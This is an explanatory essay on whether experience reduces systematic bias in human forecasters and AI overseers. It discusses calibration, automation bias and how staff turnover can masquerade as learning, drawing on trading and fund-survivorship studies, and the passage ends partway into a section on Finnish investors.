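# Does Experience Reduce Systematic Bias in Human Forecasters Who Supervise AI?

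## The question, and what counts as bias, experience and supervision

Human oversight of AI puts a person between an AI system's output and its consequences. That person, the overseer, checks a forecast and may change it, or reviews an action the system proposes and approves or rejects it. Changing the forecast or rejecting the proposal is called an override. Some overseers' mistakes lean in one direction. For example, a person may habitually push forecasts too high or approve the machine's proposals too readily. Researchers have studied errors like these for decades in investors, pilots and political forecasters, and some of this work bears on whether the errors shrink as people gain experience.

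A hypothetical planner has worked for a month at a company that sells garden furniture. The company's forecasting software predicts sales of 1,200 chairs in May. She expects a warm spring, so she raises the figure to 1,350. Later that day an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, asks permission to run a command that will delete two years of old order records. She reads the command, sees nothing wrong and approves it. She raises most of the forecasts she adjusts, usually by too much, and she approves nearly everything the agent proposes, including a few commands she should have stopped. Will these tendencies be weaker after another year in the job?

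Many employers would assume so. Whether they are right depends on which of her errors they mean, and on what the year consists of.

### Bias, noise and inaccuracy

Systematic bias is error that leans in one direction on average, so it does not cancel out over many judgements. Noise is error that scatters in both directions and averages out. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defined bias as "the average error in judgments" and noise as "the variability of error".

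Two forecasters can make errors of the same size when only one of them is biased. Suppose both estimate the percentage of stock that will sell in each of four weeks, and the true figures are 40, 55, 60 and 70. The biased forecaster always guesses high, with 45, 60, 65 and 75, while the other guesses 45, 50, 65 and 65. Both are wrong by five points every week, but the biased forecaster's estimates average 61.25 and the other's average 56.25, which is the true average. A buyer who orders once a month would order too much using the biased forecasts and the right total using the others.

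Measures of accuracy mostly don't capture this difference. The mean squared error, for example, is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. It is 25 for both forecasters, but all of it comes from the average error for the high forecaster and from the variance for the scattered one. So a person can become much more accurate without becoming any less biased. An overseer whose errors average +3 with a standard deviation of 10 has a mean squared error of 109. If a year's practice cuts the standard deviation to 4, her mean squared error drops to 25, but her forecasts are still 3 too high on average.

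Bias can also be measured for a person or for a group, and the two can differ. Kahneman's co-author Olivier Sibony gives the example of several people guessing how long a kitchen renovation will take. Nearly everyone guesses too low, by differing amounts, and the average shortfall is the group's bias. But if half of a company's planners run five points high and the other half five points low, the group has no bias, although every planner does. Finding out whether a person's bias has changed requires many judgements by that person at different times. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, call separating bias from noise in forecasts of one event "difficult, arguably impossible".

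### Calibration, overconfidence and the Brier score

Error is harder to see when a forecast is a probability, because a shipment either arrives on time or doesn't. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose the planner gives each of 50 shipments an 80% chance of arriving on time. If 40 arrive on time, she is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 do, the rate is 60% and her forecasts were 20 percentage points too high.

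Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus the share of judgements that prove right, so in the bad case hers is 80 − 60 = 20 points. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, measured it the same way for 2,860 people who forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Each forecaster's confidence was the probability they gave to the outcome they thought most likely. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by 2.1 points.

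An average like that can hide errors that cancel out. If a forecaster is right 70% of the time when she says 60%, and 80% of the time when she says 90%, and she makes both kinds of forecast equally often, her average overconfidence is zero even though her stated probabilities are wrong at both levels. Moore and colleagues therefore also sorted forecasts into bands of similar confidence and checked each band. Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be of little use for planning, which they illustrate with a weather forecaster whose city has rain on about one day in two and who therefore always puts the chance at 50%. Those forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

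The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over forecasts. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. If the planner gives each of her 50 shipments an 80% chance of arriving on time, she scores 0.16 when 40 do and 0.28 when 30 do. Had she said 60% in the second case, she would have scored 0.24. Her 20-point overestimate therefore added only 0.04 (the square of 0.2) to her score, and the other 0.24 came from not knowing which shipments would be late.

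The score goes back to the US Weather Bureau and to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to say anything other than what they believed. Ten actual rain forecasts in that paper score 0.19, against 0.42 for saying "30%" on all ten days, three of which were wet. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so the original scale runs from 0 to 2; for yes-or-no events the scale now in common use gives half those figures.)

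Satopää and colleagues describe a coin game that shows how little one can learn about bias from a Brier score alone. A researcher flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters estimate the probability of two heads, which is 0.25. The scores below follow by arithmetic.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the coin is fair, has no other information | always 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
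| Believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time | always 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.1996 |
| Takes an unrelated toss for the first flip | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Learns the true result of the first flip | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Only the forecaster with the wrong idea of the coin is biased, yet that forecaster scores better than the one who reacts to an irrelevant toss. The forecaster with better information scores best. An overseer whose Brier score improves over a year may therefore have become less biased, less erratic or better informed. Studies that report only accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

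### Leaning towards the machine, and away from it

The planner's afternoon also exposes her to automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, or missing what the machine fails to flag. Skitka measured both forms in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, against 0.18 for students without it. On six more occasions the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, and students followed the aid 3.92 times on average.

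Students in this experiment gave about 89 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 84 without it, so a person can be strongly biased towards a machine and still do better with it. They also guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so asking overseers how much they trust a system is evidently a poor way to measure how much they rely on it. One reason, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), is that people also rely on a system to save time and reduce their workload. Consistent with this, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants annotating data with AI help corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort. Experience might reduce that effort, or it might equally teach people that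 the effort is rarely worthwhile.

The opposite error is undue distrust. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and that many choose the human even after watching the algorithm do better. The planner may well make both errors in one day, trusting her feel for the spring season over good forecasting software and trusting the agent over her own reading of a command.

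For approvals, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Suppose the agent proposes 100 commands, of which 10 are faulty. In her first month, the planner approves 6 of the faulty commands and blocks 9 of the 90 sound ones. A year later, she approves 3 faulty commands and blocks 27 sound ones. A manager who looks only at the faulty commands will report that her automation bias has halved. But her total mistakes have doubled, from 15 to 30, because she has become more suspicious without getting better at telling good commands from bad. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) calls for measuring both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

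Measuring bias is harder still outside the laboratory. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes a clean method in which people judge a case unaided and then see the machine's answer, and researchers count how often a wrong answer overturns a correct first judgement. The planner never records a first judgement about the agent's commands, so her employer would have to plant faulty commands or audit old approvals to learn which way she is biased.

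### What a year on the job consists of

"Experience" covers at least tenure (time in the role), repetition (the number of judgements made) and domain expertise (knowledge of the subject). After her year the planner will have twelve more months of tenure, perhaps a few hundred forecast adjustments and many thousands of approvals. She will probably know a lot more about garden furniture but hardly more about databases. A claim that "experienced" overseers are less biased could be based on any one of these kinds of experience and be false for the others.

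Knowing more about the subject may not reduce bias. Moore and colleagues cite a 1965 study in which psychologists who read more of a patient's life history became more confident in their diagnoses without a matching gain in accuracy. In the tournament, forecasters rated their own expertise on every question, and the ratings had little relation to calibration or accuracy. Self-ratings measure how expert people feel, though, so this is weaker evidence about actual knowledge. Practice with automated systems may not help either. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that complacency, the failure to monitor an automated system properly, affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". It also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The review predates today's AI agents, and its conclusion about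 simple practice may not apply to practice in which people find out when they were wrong.

Outcome feedback, which means learning what happened after a judgement, is separate from experience of any kind. Forecasters in the tournament got both, because they saw updated Brier scores as questions closed. The planner gets feedback on the sales forecasts but on very few of the thousands of approvals she makes each year. In June she can compare the forecasts of 1,200 and 1,350 with the number of chairs actually sold. She will learn that she should have kept the order records only if somebody goes looking for them, and if she had blocked the deletion, she would probably never have learned whether it was harmless.

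### The argument for keeping people in the job

The assumption that time cures an overseer's bias rests on an argument that people seldom write out:

1. People who have judged for longer show less bias.
2. They do so because each person's bias falls with practice and feedback.
3. Supervising AI gives the same kind of practice and feedback.
4. So keeping people in the job will reduce their bias.

Step 1 compares groups, and it can be true even if nobody has learned anything. Step 2 attributes the difference between groups to individual learning, meaning that the same person's bias falls over time. The difference could instead come from selection, because a veteran group may be less biased only because its most biased members have left. Telling these explanations apart requires following the same people over time and keeping track of those who drop out.

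If individual learning explains the pattern, employers may be able to reduce bias by keeping overseers longer. If selection explains it, a company that tries to keep every overseer will also keep those whose departure would have improved the average.

Step 3 can fail even where step 2 holds. The evidence on steps 1 and 2 comes mostly from investors and forecasters, whose own judgements were later tested against prices or events. An overseer instead starts from a machine's answer. Even if investors learn to correct their own biases, it is unclear whether someone who mostly approves a machine's answers learns to do the same.

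## Individual learning and selection: two ways a group becomes less biased

Suppose a company employs 100 overseers who estimate how likely an AI system's predictions are to come true. Sixty are overconfident by 12 points and forty by 4, so the average is 8.8. During the year 34 people leave, 30 from the 12-point group and 4 from the 4-point group. The remaining 66 do not change. Their average is (30 × 12 + 36 × 4) / 66 = 7.64 points, so a manager who compares the two years will find that average overconfidence has fallen by 13%.

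The average can keep falling for years. If half of the very overconfident overseers and a tenth of the others leave every year, and the company hires nobody, the average is 6.5 after two years, 5.6 after three and 4.6 after five. On a chart, these figures look much like a learning curve, dropping quickly at first and then flattening out just above 4.

In practice some people probably do improve. Suppose each of the 66 people who stay also becomes half a point less overconfident in the first year. The average then falls by 1.66 points, to 7.14. Learning accounts for 0.5 of that and departures for 1.16, so about 70% of the fall is due to selection.

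### Splitting a change into its parts

The same split works for any group that loses members:

change in the average = (stayers after − stayers before) + (stayers before − everyone before)

The equation holds because "stayers before" cancels out. The first bracket is the change in the people who stayed, −0.5 in the example. The second is the effect of departures, −1.16. To calculate either one, an employer needs to know how biased the stayers were at the start, which requires individual records, not just a yearly average.

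The effect of departures can also be written in terms of the leavers. If a share *q* of the group leaves, the starting average is (1 − *q*) × stayers + *q* × leavers, and subtracting this from the stayers' starting average gives

effect of departures = *q* × (stayers before − leavers before)

In the example, *q* is 0.34, the leavers averaged 11.06 and the stayers 7.64, so selection changed the group's average by 0.34 × (7.64 − 11.06) = −1.16 points. Selection changes the average only if some overseers leave and their average differs from that of those who stay. If only 2% of the overseers had left, the same gap would have moved the average by less than 0.1 points.

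Selection can also make a group more biased while its remaining members improve. If 4 of the very overconfident overseers and 30 of the others leave, average overconfidence rises from 8.8 to 10.8. If everyone who stays then improves by half a point, the average is still 10.3, and a manager who saw only the group averages would conclude that the job makes people worse.

Most companies also hire, and recruits add a third part, *e* × (entrants after − stayers after), where *e* is the share of the new group who have just joined. Suppose the company replaces its 34 leavers with people as overconfident as the original 100, at 8.8 points. They add 0.34 × (8.8 − 7.14) = 0.57 points, and the group average ends the year at 7.70.

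Economists do this accounting for the average productivity of firms in an industry. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, separate the contributions of surviving firms, new firms and firms that close. They also split the survivors' contribution in two, because average productivity can rise either when firms improve or when the more productive ones gain market share. Similarly, the average bias of a group of overseers can fall when the less biased ones handle more of the cases. If two people with biases of 12 and 4 points handle equal numbers of cases, the average bias per case is 8 points. If the less biased one handles three quarters of the cases, the average falls to 6 without any change in either person's bias.

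Biologists face a similar problem when old animals differ from young ones, because individuals may change with age or animals of a certain kind may live longer. They call the second effect selective disappearance. For example, old macaques could be more sociable than young ones just because sociable macaques survive better (*Social network shrinking is explained by active and passive effects*). The balance between the two effects can differ from trait to trait within one population. In *Age-specific reproduction in female pied flycatchers*, changes within individual birds accounted for 77–91% of the explained variation in laying date, clutch size and brood size. For nest success, selective disappearance mattered about as much as individual change. An employer who learns that practice reduced one bias in its staff therefore can't assume that practice also explains a fall in another.

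### Finding out that one is bad at the job

The most biased people might leave because they are fired or because they discover that they are not good at the work. Research on trading treats this discovery as a separate kind of learning. *What do retail FX traders learn?* (Hayley and Marsh, 2016) distinguishes "learning by doing", in which traders get better with practice, from learning about ability, in which a trader's skill stays the same and she gradually finds out how skilled she is.

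Suppose a trader is either good, with a 60% chance of making money on any day, or poor, with a 40% chance, and at first she thinks the two equally likely. After one losing day, the chance that she is good falls to 40%. After three in a row it is 23%, so she quits if her rule is to leave once it drops below 25%. Out of 100 good and 100 poor traders who follow this rule, about 6 good ones and 22 poor ones will leave after three days. The remaining group will be 54% good, even though each trader has only learned about her own ability and has not become better at trading.

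On this account, results should matter most at the start of a career. A first loss takes our trader's estimate from 50% to 40%, but once he has ten more wins than losses, another loss takes it only from 98% to 97%. Hayley and Marsh looked for this pattern in the daily records of 95,617 customers of an online currency-trading platform from 2010 to 2012. A trader who had made a profit on his latest trading day was 16% less likely to quit than one who had made a loss, and the effect was much stronger in the first days of trading than after 50 days. Traders who lasted ten trading days or fewer lost about $30 a day on average, and fewer than one in ten of them finished ahead.

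Yet traders at every level of experience lost money on average, so even after poor traders quit, the remaining group was unprofitable. One reason may be that people read too much into their successes. Hayley and Marsh found that traders were about four percentage points more likely to increase their trading after a gain of a cent or so than after an equally small loss, although neither result is evidence of skill. They also discuss a model by Gervais and Odean in which traders credit wins to skill and blame losses on bad luck, so they become more overconfident at first and only later more realistic. Such traders may stay when they should quit, and then the veterans would include the most overconfident.

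In *Learning fast or slow*, a study of Taiwanese day traders, more than three quarters quit within two years, and poor performers were more likely to quit. Whether the same happens among overseers depends on how much they find out about their own errors. A trader sees his profit or loss every evening, but the garden-furniture planner rarely hears how her approvals turned out, so she would have little reason to conclude that she is bad at them.

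Employers and customers also influence which forecasters stay, and they may not select for low bias. Clements (2021) notes in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?* that the forecasting industry values things besides accuracy, and that forecasters who answer a survey anonymously may keep their place in it despite poor forecasts. An overseer who approves too much may well satisfy her employer for a long time because she works quickly.

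### Survivors who were only lucky

Departures can make the people who remain look skilled even when everyone is equally good. Suppose 1,000 traders each have an even chance of making money in any year, whatever they do, and quit after their first losing year. About 500 remain after one year, 250 after two and 31 after five. All 31 have a perfect record, and some would probably describe their methods with confidence if an employer asked, but about half of them will lose money in the sixth year.

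It would be survivorship bias to conclude from these 31 that trading is profitable, or that five years of it teaches people to win. The classic study of this bias in finance is *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992). Other researchers had found that investment funds with good past returns tended to do well again, which suggested that some managers had skill. Brown and colleagues showed that the same pattern can appear when no manager has skill, if bad funds disappear from the records and some funds take more risk than others.

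In a simplified case, a volatile fund gains or loses 20% a year with equal chances, and a cautious one gains or loses 2%, so both average zero. If any fund that loses more than 10% in a year closes, every volatile fund that survives two years gained 20% in both, while the cautious funds still average about zero. Among the survivors, the first year's winners will therefore also show gains, on average, in the second.

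Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, reran the 1992 simulation with 600 equally skilled funds, removing the worst 10% each year, which left 393 after four years. When they split the survivors into two groups by past performance, the better group did better again, as in 1992. When they split them into eight groups, the relationship was J-shaped. The worst funds in one year did better the next year than the funds just above them, because many of the worst were volatile, and volatile funds that survived tended to have done well in their other years. Among actual funds, later performance instead rose almost steadily from the worst group to the best, which suggests that some of the differences between funds were real. In a rejoinder (1997), Brown and colleagues confirmed the J-shape with their own simulations.

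The way funds close requires a larger correction. In the 1992 simulation, funds close after a single bad year, but real funds tend to close after several. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, explain that this removes funds that do badly twice in a row more often than funds that do badly once. The survivors then include too many funds whose performance reversed, so past performance looks less predictive than it is. In their data on 2,071 US share funds from 1962 to 1995, of which 725 had disappeared, past performance predicted later performance, but less well when only survivors were included. Simulations in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence* also produced false reversals when survival depended on performance over several periods. When it depended on one period, they produced false persistence, but never as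 much as studies of real funds had found.

The 1992 warning was right about what missing records can do, but it probably doesn't explain why winning funds kept winning. The effect on average returns is less disputed. Carhart and colleagues found that leaving out defunct funds raised the average annual return by only 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by 0.37 points in five-year samples and about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. Survivorship may therefore have little effect on an employer's comparison of this year's staff with last year's, but it could greatly distort a comparison based on people with 15 years' service.

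### Comparing veterans with novices

The simplest way to study experience is to measure everyone once and compare veterans with novices. This shows the effect of practice only if the veterans were once like today's novices. This isn't the case if biased people have left or the company used to hire differently.

When Hayley and Marsh analysed their currency traders this way, experience seemed to help. They measured experience in two ways, as the number of days on which a trader had been active and as the number of trades he had made. They also measured success in two ways, as whether he made money in a month and as his profit relative to the amount traded. In three of the four combinations, more experienced traders did better. (These are measures of performance and not of bias, so they bear on how to detect learning more than on whether overseers' biases shrink.)

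### Following the same people

A better method is to compare each person with herself at different times. Researchers usually do this with individual fixed effects, subtracting each person's average from her measurements and testing whether she did better than usual in the months when she had more experience. This removes any stable difference between people, such as that between overseers who are overconfident by 12 points and those who are overconfident by 4. If the 66 stayers don't change, the method shows no learning.

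For the currency traders, adding fixed effects reversed the apparent improvement with experience. A trader with 100 active days was 14% less likely to have a winning month than a novice. The better results of experienced traders had come from differences between people.

One weakness of this method is that people may learn at different rates. Fixed effects remove differences in people's initial bias, but not differences in how fast they learn. Suppose half of a company's recruits improve by 4 points and stay, and the other half don't improve and leave. A study that follows the stayers will correctly measure a 4-point improvement. But if the company persuaded everyone to stay, the average improvement would be only 2 points.

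Noise causes a subtler problem when people leave because of a bad result. Suppose 100 overseers all have a constant true bias of 8 points, but each month's measurement is either 4 or 12. In the first month 50 of them measure 12, and 25 of those get discouraged and leave. The stayers' average for that month is (50 × 4 + 25 × 12) / 75 = 6.67. The next month their average is 8, because they had been luckier than usual in the first month (regression to the mean). Anyone following the stayers would conclude that practice had made them worse by 1.33 points. The identity also gives a rise of 1.33 from the stayers and a fall of 1.33 from departures, although neither changed the group's true bias. An employer can avoid this error by taking the starting measurement from judgements that had no influence on who left, such as those of an earlier month.

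Something like this may have happened among the currency traders. Of those who traded for more than 50 days, 39% made money over their first ten days, but only 13% did over the days after the fiftieth. Hayley and Marsh suggest that early success encouraged these traders to take larger and less suitable positions. But traders with a lucky start were also more likely to stay, so their early results probably overstated their skill. Also, anyone who loses a little on average is less likely to be ahead after a long period than after ten days.

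The leavers have the opposite problem, because their records stop just after a bad run. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, illustrates it with families who have children until they have a boy and then stop. Half of the families have one boy and no girls, a quarter have one girl and one boy, and so on. Half of all the children are girls, but the average share of girls per family is only 31%, because the average gives the small families that stopped early as much weight as the large ones.

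Linnainmaa expresses this as an equation. If a person's true average is α, each result is α plus luck, and she stays for a random number of periods *T*, then

expected measured average = α + covariance of (1/*T*) with (the sum of her luck)

If bad luck shortens careers, the covariance is negative and people look worse than they are. Linnainmaa estimated this effect for 2,599 US mutual funds, using a model in which investors gradually learn how good each fund is. By one standard measure, the average fund seemed to trail the market by 0.71% a year after adjusting for risk, but he estimated that it was actually 0.05% ahead. Funds that closed in their fifth year looked especially bad, and Linnainmaa argues that some of them were unlucky. He points out that the same bias affects estimates of individual investors' skill and fixed-effects estimates of chief executives' skill.

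An overseer who resigns after three months of poor results will therefore probably look more biased in the records than she was. Averaging over judgements instead of people removes this distortion but gives more weight to the overseers who stay longest.

### Tenure, calendar time and joining date

Even if nobody left, it would be hard to say what had changed people. The table shows the average overconfidence, in points, of three imaginary groups of recruits.

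| Joined | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 2025 | | 10 | 9 |
| 2026 | | | 10 |

One explanation is that each year in the job reduces a person's overconfidence by one point. Another is that better software reduces everyone's overconfidence by one point each calendar year, while hiring gets worse, making each group of recruits one point more overconfident than the last. Both explanations fit every number in the table. More data of the same kind would not help, because a person's tenure always equals the current year minus the year she joined. Following the same people doesn't solve this either, because their joining dates stay fixed while their tenure and the calendar year increase together.

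Researchers get around the problem by assuming that one of the three has no effect, or by measuring experience differently. Clements studied a quarterly survey of professional forecasters in the United States and compared people who had answered the same round. New forecasters joined in waves, for instance when the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took over the survey, and a wave that arrived when the economy was calm would otherwise have looked unusually skilled. But this comparison can't separate the effect of tenure from that of joining date, and Clements couldn't separate experience from age because he didn't know how old the forecasters were.

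Hayley and Marsh counted the days each trader was active, so two people who opened accounts in the same month could have very different amounts of experience. This separates experience from calendar time, but traders choose how often to trade. They traded sooner after a profit than after a loss, so their experience depended partly on how well they had already done. An employer could do better by randomly assigning some recruits twice as many cases as others.

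### Correcting for those who left

The Heckman correction is the standard statistical method for samples in which some people are not missing at random. In the first of its two stages, researchers use data on everyone, including the leavers, to estimate each person's chance of staying. Someone who stayed despite a low estimated chance probably had an advantage that the data don't capture, such as unusual determination. The inverse Mills ratio estimates the size of this unmeasured advantage. It is about 0.2 for a person with a 90% chance of staying and about 1.2 for a person with a 30% chance.

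In the second stage, they add this ratio to the analysis of experience and bias. If determined people are also less biased, stayers' bias will vary with the ratio, and the analysis can separate that variation from the effect of experience. This works only if the unmeasured influences on staying and on bias follow the assumed statistical distribution, usually a bell curve.

The method also needs at least one variable that affects whether people stay but not how biased they are. Without it, the ratio is only a nonlinear function of the variables already in the analysis, and the result depends almost entirely on that function's exact shape. Such variables are scarce. For overseers, one might be the change in each person's commute after an office move, which would make some people leave but probably has nothing to do with their overconfidence. A pay rise at a rival company would be a worse choice,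 since the rival may hire away the best people.

To correct for which traders stay active, Hayley and Marsh used the share of traders in the same city who were active that month. They assumed that people trade more when their neighbours do, but no better or worse. That is open to doubt, since neighbours may also exchange bad tips. After the correction, there was still no sign that practice helped. A trader with 100 active days was 6.4% less likely to have a winning month than a novice, compared with 14% less likely in the analysis with fixed effects alone. The apparent decline should shrink in this way if part of it came from traders who quit just after a bad month.

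Carhart and colleagues could check the correction because, unusually, they had the records of the dead funds. In the complete records, each extra percentage point in annual fees went with a return about 1.15 points lower, after allowing for other features of the funds. Among funds that survived the next five years, the figure was 0.44 points. The correction raised it to 0.71, closing less than half of the gap. When they looked at fees alone, the correction moved the estimate further from the complete-record figure of 1.14 points, from 0.85 to 0.72. The researchers attribute this to missing information on past performance, which predicts both survival and later returns. An employer whose records omit something similar has no complete data to check against, and so would not discover the error.

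A more modest approach is to work out how much the missing people could matter. Clements describes a proposal by Engelberg, Manski and Williams for surveys whose members come and go. It assumes only that the absent forecasters' views changed by amounts within the range seen among those who answered both times. In the example of the 100 overseers, the 66 who stayed might have improved by 0.5 points on average, with individual results ranging from an improvement of 2 points to a deterioration of 1. If the 34 who left would have fallen anywhere in that range, the average effect of a year's practice on all 100 lies between about zero and an improvement of about 1 point. Clements points out that even this range may be too narrow if the missing people differ systematically from those who remain.

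## What trading records show about individual investors

The currency traders who stayed active lost money at every level of experience, but losses can come from bad luck, trading costs or poor information as well as from bias. Brokerage records of share trading are more useful for studying bias, because they contain the date and price of every purchase and sale. Researchers can use them to check whether an investor's decisions lean in one direction, and whether they lean less after 40 trades than after five.

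### Selling winners and keeping losers

The bias economists have studied most in these records is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. Suppose an investor bought shares in two companies at €10 each, and one now trades at €12 and the other at €8. She needs cash, and she sells the first to avoid taking a loss on the second. But the price she paid has no bearing on which share will do better from now on. If she regularly chooses this way, she will sell winners too early and keep losers too long.

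Investors can have sensible reasons to sell a winner. They may want to trim a holding that has grown too large, or they may expect the price to fall back. Feng and Seasholes (2005), in *Do Investor Sophistication and Trading Experience Eliminate Behavioral Biases in Financial Markets?*, checked several such reasons among Chinese investors. People who want to trim a holding sell part of it, but these investors sold the whole holding almost 80% of the time. Trading costs could not explain the pattern, since they were the same percentage for cheap and expensive shares, and China did not tax capital gains. The preference for selling winners also remained after the researchers allowed for each share's recent returns. They also cite a study of US investors in which the winners people sold tended to keep rising and the losers they kept tended to keep falling.

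A single sale therefore can't show whether an investor has this bias, because selling a winner is sometimes right. The bias is a pattern across many sales, measured against an investor whose decisions don't depend on what she paid. Few people meet that benchmark. Feng and Seasholes reviewed the earlier research and noted that every group of investors in it showed the bias, including professional futures traders.

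### Measuring one investor in one year

Counting sales is not enough to measure the effect. If most of an investor's shares have risen, she will sell mostly winners even if she chooses at random. Researchers therefore estimate a hazard rate, the probability that she sells a share on a given day if she has not sold it before. A simple model for one investor in one year is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*β* × *G*)

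*t* is the number of days since she bought the share, and *h*₀(*t*) is her usual chance of selling after that many days. *G* is 1 on days when the share trades above its purchase price and 0 on other days. People sell many shares soon after buying them, so the model includes *t* to compare shares she has held equally long. e^*β* is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 3 means she is three times as likely to sell on a day when the share is in profit, and a ratio of 1 means the purchase price makes no difference.

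Suppose that over a year her shares spend a combined 400 days above their purchase prices and 600 days below. She sells 12 times at a gain and 6 times at a loss. If her usual chance of selling stays constant, the daily rates are 12/400 = 3% for gains and 6/600 = 1% for losses, so the hazard ratio is 3. A manager who counted only sales would estimate it at 12/6 = 2.

However, an estimate from one investor's trades in a single year is rough. If three of the 12 winning sales had been losing ones, the ratio would have been 1.5. We can learn little from a change in one investor's ratio from one year to the next, so studies of learning have to combine data from many investors.

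For days when an investor sells something, the older method subtracts the fraction of her losers that she sold from the fraction of her winners that she sold. Feng and Seasholes show that the result depends on how many stocks she owns. An investor who sells one winner scores 0.5 if she owns two winners and two losers, but 0.1 if she owns ten of each. Since people tend to own more stocks as they keep investing, this measure could fall with experience even if their habits stayed the same.

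### Chinese investors from their first trade

Feng and Seasholes followed 1,511 people who opened accounts at two branches of a Chinese brokerage between January 1999 and December 2000. The rules allowed each person only one account, so the researchers saw every investor's first purchase and all later ones. They measured experience as the number of positions an investor had taken so far, where a position starts when someone buys a company's shares and ends when she has sold them all. They then estimated how much a loss or a gain affected the chance of a sale at each level of experience.

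| Position number | Hazard ratio for selling at a loss | Hazard ratio for selling at a gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th | 0.48 | 4.89 |
| 6th to 10th | 0.54 | 4.80 |
| 16th to 20th | 0.62 | 4.73 |
| 26th to 30th | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| 41st and later | 0.86 | 3.70 |

Novices were 52% less likely to sell a share when it was trading at a loss. From the 41st position on, investors were only 14% less likely to do so, which means the reluctance to sell losing shares had fallen by 72%. The eagerness to sell winners fell by only 31%, and it hardly changed over the first 25 positions.

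The 72% figure depends on the details of the model. When Feng and Seasholes allowed for each share's returns over the previous 20 days, the loss ratio rose from 0.60 to 1.06, so investors were no longer reluctant to sell losers by the 41st position. They were still eager to sell winners, with a ratio of 3.34.

They also studied what they called sophistication, the differences between investors that existed before they began trading. They measured it by the number of ways a person was allowed to place orders, whether she bought more than one stock on her first day, and her age and gender. In their main example, a 30-year-old man who had five ways to trade and bought more than one stock on his first day was no longer reluctant to sell losers by his 16th position. He was still about three times as likely to sell when a share was in profit.

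Much of that result comes from his being a man. The same estimates imply a ratio of about 0.79 for a 30-year-old woman with the same permissions, start and number of positions, and she would not reach 1 until her 41st position. Gender is a doubtful measure of sophistication, since Feng and Seasholes themselves cite research that attributes gender differences in trading to men's greater overconfidence.

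### Why the Chinese records leave selection open

Feng and Seasholes pooled all investors to estimate one ratio for each level of experience, but the top and bottom rows of the table cover different groups. Everyone in the sample took a first position, while the median investor took seven and only about a quarter took 17 or more. Investors who reached 41 positions within two years were unusually active, and they may have been less biased from the start.

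Selection alone could in principle produce the whole pattern for losses. Suppose three quarters of investors have a loss ratio of 0.36 and stop trading early, while the rest have a ratio of 0.86 and keep trading. The pooled ratio would start at about 0.48 and end at 0.86, as in the table, even though no investor's ratio had changed.

Some of the evidence counts against this extreme case. When Feng and Seasholes drew separate curves for frequent and infrequent traders, reluctance to sell losers faded with experience in both groups. Frequent traders therefore seem to have changed during the two years, although their curve still includes some who stopped trading earlier than others. The age and gender controls also help, but they remove only differences that the brokerage recorded. The researchers also let the usual chance of a sale vary between positions, but this doesn't settle the matter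 because it doesn't let sensitivity to losses vary between investors.

Feng and Seasholes also looked at about 1,400 accounts opened before 1999. These investors were less reluctant to sell losing investments at every stage, with ratios that rose from 0.49 to 0.91, compared with 0.42 to 0.80 for the newer accounts. They attribute the gap to earlier trading that their data did not capture. But the older accounts in the sample were those still active in 1999, so the gap could equally exist because biased investors had already quit.

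The same question applies to an earlier study of another bias, which Feng and Seasholes built on. List (2003) studied the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it, among people who trade sports memorabilia. Dealers who made eleven or more trades in a typical month did not show the effect. They may have learned to part with their goods, or dealers who couldn't bear to may have gone out of business.

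### Finnish investors, year by year

Separating these explanations requires a longer record and an estimate for each person. In *Learning by Trading*, Seru, Shumway and Stoffman (2010) used Finnish investors' records from 1995 to 2003 to estimate each investor's disposition effect in each year with a hazard model. A January 2007 draft put the median investor's ratio at 2.9, meaning that this investor was almost three times as likely to sell a gain as a loss.

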